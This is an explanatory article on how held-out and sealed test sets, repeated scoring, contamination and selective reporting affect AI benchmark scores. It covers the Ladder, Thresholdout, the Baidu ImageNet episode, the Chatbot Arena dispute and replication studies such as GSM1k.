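# Sealed test sets and independent verification in AI evaluation

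## What is a held-out test set, and what can go wrong with it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. The result is usually a single number, such as 70% of questions right. Readers expect a system with that score to get about 70% of similar questions right. This forecast goes wrong when the benchmark questions, or repeated feedback from them, have shaped the system.

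A held-out test set, or holdout, is a set of questions that plays no part in training or development and is used only to measure the finished system. Two common safeguards build on this older idea. The owner of a benchmark can seal it, which stops developers from reading the questions before scoring and often afterwards too. In independent verification, someone other than the developer runs the test, or checks the questions, the scoring and the result.

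### Training, validation and test data

Machine-learning developers traditionally divide their data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. During training, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers on the training examples are mostly right. Developers use the validation set to make choices that training does not settle, such as how large to make the system or when to stop training. They try several versions and keep the one with the best validation score. They use the test set once, at the end.

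The score on the training set is almost useless for predicting how a system will do on new questions. A program that merely stored 10,000 training questions with their answers would score 100% on them and zero on everything else. The validation score is less misleading, but it is still too high. If a developer picks the version with the top score out of twenty, that score is due partly to quality and partly to luck, and the luck does not carry over to new questions. The test score avoids both problems because nothing about the system depended on the test questions. *Model Evaluation 2*, a set of university lecture slides by Raschka, states that test error is an unbiased estimate (right on average) if the test sample and the model were chosen independently.

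Suppose a finished system would answer a fraction p of an endless supply of mathematics questions correctly. If 500 questions are drawn at random, each has a chance p of being one the system gets right, so the expected score is p, however the developer built the system. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) put more weight on a further assumption, that training and test data come from the same distribution, because patterns from training then hold at test time. That assumption helps to explain why a system does well, but a fair measurement requires only a random draw that had no influence on the system.

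### How precise is a score?

Even a fair test is only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score, meaning its typical distance from the true rate, is then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Take a system that gets 350 of 500 questions right. Here p = 0.7 and n = 500, so the standard error is the square root of 0.21/500, or about 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

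The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two systems each score around 70% on separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be luck. Giving both systems the same questions reduces this error, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. If their question-by-question results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to about 2 points. Miller complains that the industry habit is to print the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead is larger than chance would explain.

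The formula also breaks down in some common situations, such as when questions are related or the test is small. Suppose the 500 questions are really 100 problems with five parts each, and a system that solves one part always solves the other four. The test then has only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 4.6 points instead of 2. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such clusters made the standard error three times as large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the central limit theorem, which the formula is based on, when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case of a system that gets 30 out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

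A test score can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the specific questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Benchmark accuracy has less uncertainty because the choice of questions doesn't add any. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on similar questions. Held-out test sets are mostly of interest for estimating generalized accuracy.

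None of these error bars account for leaked questions or an incorrect answer key, which shift the score without widening the interval around it.

### Where the practice came from

In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs judged machine translation research to be more show than substance, and American funding for it nearly disappeared for decades. When DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, backed speech and language technology in the 1980s, it had its contractors take the same tests. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, supplied the test data. The linguist Mark Liberman and the statistician David Donoho later described this arrangement as the common task method, in which competitors train on the same public data and a referee scores their entries on data they cannot see.

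Early practice was looser than that description. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules for one of the first rounds. About half of the recorded speech was for training, and the rest was divided into a development test set and an evaluation test set. The Bureau picked subsets of 100 spoken sentences. The two contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN, received these at most a few weeks before the meeting, and ran and scored their own systems. Pallett forbade them to tune a system to the test material through repeated use. He allowed exceptions for comparing grammars, algorithms and architectures, but conceded that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material".

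The test also leaked, because both contractors had the full list of 2,200 sentences from which it was drawn. BBN had written the list, and some of the grammars (the rules for which word sequences a system should expect) were fitted to it. Three speakers whose voices were new to the systems also visited each laboratory to read sentences aloud, but those sentences came from the same list.

According to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021), once scoring became regular, researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon evaluating themselves every hour. Hourly scoring is only practical when researchers have the test data in their own laboratory, and many later benchmarks published their test questions and relied on researchers not to use them in training. NIST still runs tests on data it does not release. A programme it launched in July 2026 tests volunteered models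 in its own closed environment, so far on a very small scale (NIST, 2026).

### Why large language models strain the norm

Test questions are easy to keep out of training when the training set is a file that comes with the benchmark. Large language models, however, train on text from much of the web. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how control over the data has changed. Benchmark designers used to specify both the training and the test data. Now developers choose the training data and often keep it private, while benchmark designers choose the test data and often publish it. Outsiders who want to check whether the two overlap then have only the test data.

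Zhang and colleagues give three ways test material can get into training data. A developer's crawler may collect the benchmark from a public site such as GitHub. The benchmark may be made from public text, as with reading questions about Wikipedia articles, so that the model has been trained on the source text even if it was never trained on the questions. Or an evaluator may send the questions to a model over the internet, and the company may store them and train a later model on them. This third route is a problem for sealed tests because running the test can expose its questions.

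The developer could settle the matter by measuring the overlap and publishing it. Zhang and colleagues checked the flagship models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found adequate information for nine. Four had open training data, and five had published overlap figures or methods. Openness does not appear to have improved since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades companies on openness, and the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data among the most opaque areas. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes tougher indicators and four companies not graded before.

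Scale also makes the word "unseen" ambiguous. In the classical scheme, a test question may closely resemble or even duplicate a training question, and the score is still a fair forecast of performance on future questions from the same source, because those will repeat training questions at the same rate. But someone who asks whether a language model can do mathematics usually wants to know whether it can solve problems unlike any it was trained on. Sculley and colleagues propose to make this the standard by requiring that no test item be too similar to anything in the training data. They leave open how to measure "too similar", and outsiders could not apply the rule anyway to a training set that only the company can search.

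### Four failures on one test

Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 500 questions, and a model would get 70% right on an endless supply of questions of the same kind and difficulty.

**Contamination** means that test questions, answers or close copies of them get into the training data. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions were posted on a web forum with their solutions, and the model now reproduces all 100 answers. It still gets 70% of the other 400 right (280), so it scores 380 out of 500, or 76%. The extra 6 points are inflation, the part of a score that would vanish on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. They amount to about three standard errors, and a test ten times as long would be inflated by the same 6 points if the same share of questions had leaked. Exposure doesn't always cause inflation, because a model can be trained on a question once and retain nothing useful.

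**Adaptive overfitting** occurs when scores rise because earlier scores on the same test set guided the design. It can happen without any leak. For example, a developer might submit a new version to a 500-question mathematics test each week, receive one percentage, and keep the latest change if the percentage went up. A change that doesn't improve the model's mathematics can still move the score by a point by changing whether it gets five borderline questions right. The developer keeps the lucky changes and drops the unlucky ones, so after fifty rounds the score slightly overstates the model's mathematical ability. The size of the overstatement depends on the number of rounds and on how much information each reported score reveals.

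**Benchmark-specific optimisation**, also called benchmaxxing, is training towards a benchmark's style, format or grader without using its actual questions. For example, if every answer on a mathematics test is a whole number below 1,000 and half the questions are about counting, the developer can generate 100,000 practice problems with the same features. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the broader practice "training on the test task" and say that, unlike training on test data, it is not malpractice. The gain may well survive on 500 new questions in the old style, in which case it isn't inflation in the sense above, but it would be a mistake to read the score as general mathematical skill. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchmaxxing from the leaking of test examples and identifies it by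 a high score that does not carry over to altered or freshly written variants.

**Measurement error** covers faults in the test itself. If 25 of the 500 answers in the key are wrong, a flawless system scores 95%, and the 70% model scores about 66.5%. A system that scores 98% on such a test has matched some of the wrong answers, which is a reason to suspect it has seen the key. The test harness (the prompts, tools, limits and scoring code) can also introduce errors. For example, the code may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", or a length limit may cut off a long solution before the final line.

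### What sealing can fix

Sealing a test set helps prevent contamination, because a crawler cannot collect questions that were never on the web. The questions must also stay sealed during the test, but a model that runs on its developer's servers receives all 500 of them there. Sculley and colleagues would consider a test leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. Some designs try to avoid this problem, but they are more expensive or less convenient.

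To prevent adaptive overfitting, the test's owner has to limit how many scores it gives out as well as keep the questions secret, because the developer who submitted every week never needed to read a question. Sealing the test helps against benchmark-specific optimisation only to the extent that the style of the questions is also secret. It rarely can be, since developers must know the answer format to take part. Someone outside the company can reveal this kind of optimisation by testing the same mathematics in a different form.

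Sealing a test set can make errors in its answer key harder to find. Thousands of users may notice the 25 wrong answers in a public test, but the owner of a sealed one has to find them alone. Zhang and colleagues note that unless a trustworthy third party sees a private test set, everyone else depends on a single organisation's opinion of its validity. An outside checker can rework the answers, rerun the scoring code and ask how many tests the developer took before choosing which to publish. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists such selective reporting as a flaw, alongside contamination and bias in the test data. It contrasts AI testing with school and professional examinations, which have proctors, identity checks and appeals.

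An outside check does not replace sealing either, because a careful outsider who reruns the 500 leaked questions on the contaminated model will get 76% again.

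## How does repeated testing wear out a test set when no question has leaked?

Repeated scores from a sealed test can cause adaptive overfitting even if no question leaks. How fast the error builds up depends mostly on whether the developer chose the models before or after seeing any scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose that k models are finished before anyone draws the n test questions. For one model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true rate by more than ε. That chance is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n), whatever the true rate is. For k models, the chance that at least one score misses by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Statisticians call this step a union bound. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives a limit that all k errors stay within, with 95% confidence:

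ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n))

With 10,000 questions, the limit is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on the number of models only through a logarithm. A test set used only to grade finished, unrelated models would therefore last a very long time.

### When each model depends on earlier scores

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from this bound and explains why it fails once developers react to their scores. Hoeffding's inequality requires that the model would have been the same whichever questions were drawn. But if a developer uses 20 scores to build the 21st model, different questions would have produced different scores and so a different 21st model.

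The formula can still give a bound if k counts every model that might have been submitted, but the limit is then nearly 10 points. An exact score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values, so 20 submissions have about 10^80 possible score histories, each of which could lead to a different next model.

That is only an upper bound, but Blum and Hardt also describe an attack that makes the error actually grow. For example, a participant who knows nothing about the subject might take a yes/no test with 10,000 questions.

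1. The participant fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submits them all. The scores cluster around 50%, typically half a point above or below.
2. The participant reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so that a sheet with 49.6% becomes one with 50.4%. All 400 sheets are now at or above 50%, and their average is 50.4%.
3. For each question, the participant gives the answer that most of the 400 sheets give.

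On any one question, about 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The final sheet, which uses the majority answer to each question, therefore scores about 56%. On new questions the participant would still get 50%. If all 401 sheets had been fixed in advance, the formula would have limited the error to 2.2 points.

The gain is proportional to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions roughly double it, and 1,600 sheets would give about 62.5%. Blum and Hardt discard the below-half sheets instead of reversing them, which gives about 54.5% after 400 submissions, but the gain still grows in proportion to √(k/n). Rounding the published scores helps little unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to the fifth decimal place at the time.

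A developer who keeps every change that raises the test score is doing something similar to guessing answers by coin toss and keeping the guesses that score well, only less efficiently. Still, real competitions have usually shown much less overfitting than the theory permits, and *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews the reasons.

### Baidu and ImageNet, 2015

The best-known case of excessive testing comes from the ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest. Its organisers kept the test answers on a server and allowed each team two submissions a week. They reported in a notice on ImageNet (2015) that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts between November 2014 and May 2015. The team made at least 200 submissions in that time, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of these came within five days in March.

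The organisers named two advantages. The team could pick the best of many nearly identical systems, which they called "a small but potentially significant advantage", and it could use the test data to decide which methods to pursue. For a system with a 5% error rate on 100,000 images, one score has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, so the best of 200 equally good attempts would look about 0.2 points better than it is, or less if the attempts make similar mistakes. That difference matters only when the leading teams are very close. The advantage from using the test data to choose methods is harder to estimate because it depends on what the team did with the scores.

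The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu to stay out for 12 months. The team apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu then dismissed Ren Wu, lead author on the paper reporting the results. According to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules in image recognition*, the company's review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. Wu told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

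### The Ladder: report only clear improvements

A submission limit slows adaptive overfitting without changing how much a team learns from each score. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reduces how much the team learns. The organiser sets a step size, such as one percentage point, and the leaderboard shows a team's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. If a team with 70% on the leaderboard submits a system that scores 70.6%, it sees 70% again and cannot tell whether the new system was slightly better or much worse.

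This works because it reduces the number of possible histories. However many submissions a team makes, its score can rise by a full point at most about 100 times, and a list of those rises describes everything the team has learned. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to this smaller set of histories to show that the error in the best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the team follows. They also prove that no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log(k)/n), even for models fixed in advance.

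The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 10,000 questions, 400 submissions and the best choice of step (about 5 points), their theorem allows an error of about 16 points, which is more than the majority-vote attack achieves with no protection. But the allowed error grows slowly with the number of submissions. A million submissions raise it only to about 19 points, whereas an attacker could use that many to recover practically every answer from an ordinary leaderboard.

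The Ladder does much better in experiments than its proof guarantees. On average, only six or seven of 400 coin-toss sheets in random order beat all the earlier ones, so an attacker learns about very few of them. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a version that sets its own step with a significance test, and the error stayed within what luck would produce among that many random sheets. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder's ranking was very close to Kaggle's. The participants had barely overfitted, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking, but it doesn't show that the competition needed the Ladder.

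The method puts honest participants at a disadvantage because they get no credit for a real improvement smaller than the step, and the method doesn't help them tell a near miss from a failure. It also assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds, so a team with 30 accounts would need a test 30 times as long.

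Current benchmarks rarely have just one score, which is a more serious limitation. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that grade models on several criteria and let users weight them as they like. Many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting, and each new record reveals information about the test set. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed still grows only with log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches some multiple of log k, the size needed grows with √k, and reporting only records no longer has an advantage.

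Allouah and Duchi tested this on stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attacker submitted random "routers", programs that send each prompt to one of two language models, and combined them by majority vote. It made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. For each benchmark, they measured the gap between scores on the reused questions and on held-out ones, and took the 90th percentile over repeated trials. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this gap was 4.1 points when the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall average. It rose to 8.4 points when the leaderboard revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had equaled or beaten on every task. In that setting, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the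 leaderboard revealed only records in the overall average. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

### Thresholdout: answer only when something is wrong

The Ladder protects one number, the best score so far. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a method meant to let an analyst check almost any result against a holdout. The analyst has the training data but can reach the holdout only through a program. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, the program computes the answer on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, say 4 points, plus some random noise. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If it is larger, the program returns the holdout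 answer, also with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

Dwork and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how an ordinary holdout can mislead a careful analyst. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each, labelled every record at random, and split the records equally into a training set and a holdout. No classifier can be right more than half the time on such data. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training half, and classified records by their combined vote. The classifier scored more than 63% on the holdout because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the attributes. When the same analyst used the holdout through Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared and the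 reported accuracy was right to within the 4-point threshold. In a second run, in which 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. As with the Ladder, the constants are unfavourable. To guarantee answers within 5 points over 400 queries, allowing only one overfitted query, the theorem requires a holdout of more than six million records. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

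The proof relies on differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without exposing anyone in it. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record would hardly change the probability of any output. In a test set, the questions take the place of the people. If no single question has much influence on the scores, a developer can learn little from them about the quirks of individual questions, and a model built on the scores cannot fit those quirks either. The protection holds whatever the developer does with the scores afterwards, and it weakens only gradually as more scores are released, so it covers models that depend on earlier results. Dwork and colleagues had introduced this use of differential privacy in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

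### Are these defences in use?

Neither method has become standard. In 2015, Kaggle used a simpler approach, limiting how often teams could submit and ranking them at the end on a second test set whose scores nobody had seen during the competition. This is effective but requires a closing date, which a permanent leaderboard doesn't have. Allouah and Duchi note that benchmarks now commonly publish results task by task, which gives far more feedback than the Ladder would.

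Many developers don't keep a separate test set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice. One of its examples is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose developers kept the version with the best validation score and reported that same score. The paper suggests that researchers accept this because they believe comparing one tuned model with another is still fair.

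The methods most similar to the Ladder today are research proposals. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) deals with AI agents that revise themselves and check each revision on the same benchmark. Its method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether a revision passed and sets the standard of proof to account for every possible sequence of passes and failures.

### The best of many private attempts

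A score can also be too high because the developer chose which result to publish, even if they learned nothing from the test. Suppose a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes the best score. If the variants' errors are independent, that score is on average about two standard errors above the true rate. On a 500-question test where each score has a standard error of 2 points, the excess is about 4 points, or about 2.8 if the variants' results have a correlation of 0.5. The excess grows slowly with the number of independent variants, from about 1.5 standard errors for ten to 2.5 for a hundred.

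The models here are fixed in advance, so the formula with k models applies. But a reader needs to know k to use it. If the developer reports only the best-scoring model, the reader will apply the error bar for a single model.

Public leaderboards create the same bias even when every developer submits only once, because the top entry was probably lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this "winner's curse" by repeatedly ranking the models on smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks. They measure how far the winner's score in each sample exceeds its score on the full test, then scale the result to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and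 seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To test the correction, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. It adjusts only for luck in the choice of tasks, which affects sealed tests as much as public ones. It cannot account for attempts that never appeared on the leaderboard.

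To avoid an inflated score, a developer can choose the best variant on some of the questions and score it on the rest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating this over many random splits and averaging the results, so that the final figure reflects the selection process but not the luck that helped the chosen variant win.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena) is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a rating for each model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak.

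In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. By sampling contests on the site, they found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under false names and could then publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

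To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from publishing only the best variant, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

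Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from random numbers with an arbitrarily chosen spread, not from its voting data. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical entries had overlapping error intervals, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation did not separate picking a better variant from picking a lucky one. Only picking a lucky one makes the rating wrong, and that error shrinks as votes accumulate.

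Arena is right about the distinction, and 100 points is too large a difference to be luck. But the overlapping intervals do not refute the complaint, because a developer who can choose between scores benefits from such random variation. The identical entries had intervals of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. At that precision, the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 21 points too high, enough to overtake several models. With 3,000 votes each, the overestimate would be closer to 13 points. The size of the problem depends on how many votes the private tests collect and whether Arena collects new ones before publishing a rating.

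Private testing also gives a developer data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all test prompts, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 30% between them. They also trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and tested them against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that the result does not carry over directly to its own ratings, because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes.

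If the gain is real, fresh votes will not remove it, because the developer has optimised for the benchmark and new prompts resemble the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, uses a mathematical model to analyse the same weakness in private benchmarks. In the model, each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests for, and the evaluator can prevent specialisation only by continually adding new kinds of task.

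Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider may test at once, for example to three. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response did not address the cherry-picking. In May 2025 the company, then called LMArena (2025), began to mark a rating as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stayed until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena (2026) gives any model it tested anonymously before release a preliminary rating until the model has collected enough new votes. Providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, and the policy does not require anyone to publish how many they tried.

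## How much do scores fall when models face new questions?

Researchers can measure score inflation by building a second test the same way as the first. They take questions from the same kind of source, give the question writers the same instructions, keep the scoring rule, and run the same models on both tests. A model finished before the new questions were written cannot have trained on them, so inflation on the old test shows up as a lower score on the new one.

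Other things show up as a drop too. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divide it into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − new score)

Here p₁ is the share the model would get right of an unlimited number of questions written like the old ones, and p₂ is the same share for questions written like the new ones. The first bracket contains the inflation, plus any luck in which old questions were drawn. The second is the difference in difficulty, and the third is luck in which new questions were drawn.

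The contaminated model from the 500-question mathematics test scores 76%, although its true rate is 70%. Suppose the new questions are slightly harder, so that its true rate on them is 67%, and bad luck lowers its score to 66%. The score falls by 10 points, of which 6 are inflation, 3 are due to the harder questions, and 1 is due to luck. Someone who knows only the two scores cannot work out this breakdown. A longer test would reduce the effect of luck but not the difference in difficulty.

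Some models can also drop much more than others even if none of the original scores were inflated. Suppose two models have uninflated scores, and the new questions cut each model's odds of a right answer by a quarter. A model at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 14.25 to 1, or 93.4%. A model at 70% falls to 63.6%, losing about four times as many points.

### New photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

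Recht and colleagues made new versions of two tests that image-recognition researchers had used for years. In CIFAR-10, models identify which of ten kinds of object a tiny picture shows. The team drew about 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that supplied the originals. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, they gathered 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, one of the original sources. They tested dozens of published models on the old and new versions.

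Every model was less accurate on the new test images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers compared the ImageNet loss to about five years of progress in the field.

However, the pattern of the drops did not fit adaptive overfitting. If years of tuning to the old test had caused them, each point gained on the old test should have come with less than a point on the new one. Instead, each point came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on both tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models performed poorly under even a small change of that kind.

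The researchers had tried to match the original test set's difficulty. They asked paid workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given object, and used the share of workers who picked each photograph to measure how clear an example it was. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on a new test set matched to the original on this measure, but by only about 3 points on a version restricted to photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked. On a version made up of the most frequently picked photographs, it rose by about 2 points. A seemingly minor choice about which photographs to include could therefore turn a large drop into a small gain.

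In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) describe a flaw in the matching itself. Only a handful of workers had judged each photograph, so the measured shares were noisy. The photographs from the new Flickr search were also poorer examples, on average, than those in ImageNet. A new photograph that 70% of workers had picked was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same share to be a poor example rated too high by chance. As a result, matching on the noisy shares made the new set harder. After the researchers corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

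### Kaggle competitions

Organisers can avoid the difficulty problem if they set the second test aside before anyone competes. Kaggle competitions do this by splitting the test data into a public part and a hidden part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared entrants' scores on the two parts in more than 100 of these competitions. When the organiser divides the data at random, the two parts are equally difficult on average, so any systematic difference in scores comes from adaptation to the public part.

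The researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had submitted many versions and watched the public ranking. This is cleaner evidence than the ImageNet comparison because nobody had to recreate the data. But the setting discouraged overfitting. Unlike a company that will report the public score itself, Kaggle's entrants had a reason not to chase that score, because they knew the hidden part of the test set would decide the result.

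### Why repeated scoring did so little harm

The coin-tossing attack in the previous section gained 6 points from 400 submissions on a yes/no test. Researchers made far more submissions to ImageNet, and two papers from 2019 help explain why this inflated scores so little.

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues showed that ImageNet models agreed with one another much more often than their accuracy alone would predict. This agreement reduces the effect of luck on the difference between two models' scores. Suppose two models are each right on 75% of 10,000 questions. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 37.5% of the questions, and the difference between their scores would have a standard error of √(0.375/10,000), or 0.6 points. If exactly one is right on only 10% of the questions, the standard error is 0.3 points.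 A developer who keeps the best of many similar versions is therefore choosing among scores that differ little by chance, whereas the coin-tossing attacker relied on unrelated answer sheets.

The number of possible answers also affects overfitting, an effect that Feldman, Frostig and Hardt studied in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse*. On a yes/no test, about half of 400 random answer sheets are right on any one question, and the attack works by finding a slight excess over half. With 1,000 possible labels, an average of 0.4 of the 400 sheets are right on a question. On most questions no sheet is right, so a vote among the sheets can't reveal the correct answer.

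On a test with n questions and m possible answers to each, provably no strategy using k submissions can produce an error in the score much larger than √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is greater, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 400 submissions, 10,000 questions and 1,000 possible answers, the larger term is k/n, or 4 percentage points. For a yes/no test with the same number of submissions and questions, the figure is √(k/n), or 20 points.

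Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both papers and the Ladder paper, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* treats rankings of models, more than their scores, as the scientific product of a benchmark. The ImageNet result supports this view. If a test's photographs are a little too easy, it overstates every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking stays correct. The ranking can change only if the fault raises some models' scores more than others.

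### New questions for language models

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems whose questions and answers have been public since 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) reported results on GSM1k, a replacement set of more than 1,000 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

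Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on new questions than on GSM8K. Several model families scored lower at almost every size, while many of the strongest models of the time scored about the same. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if some of them had partly memorised the test.

The small drops among the strongest models are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that gets 95% right loses little when the questions become slightly harder. Comparing model families that had similar scores on the old test is more informative. If one family drops by several points and another does not, a general increase in difficulty is a poor explanation. Even then, the family that dropped may have learned the style of GSM8K from practice problems without training on its questions.

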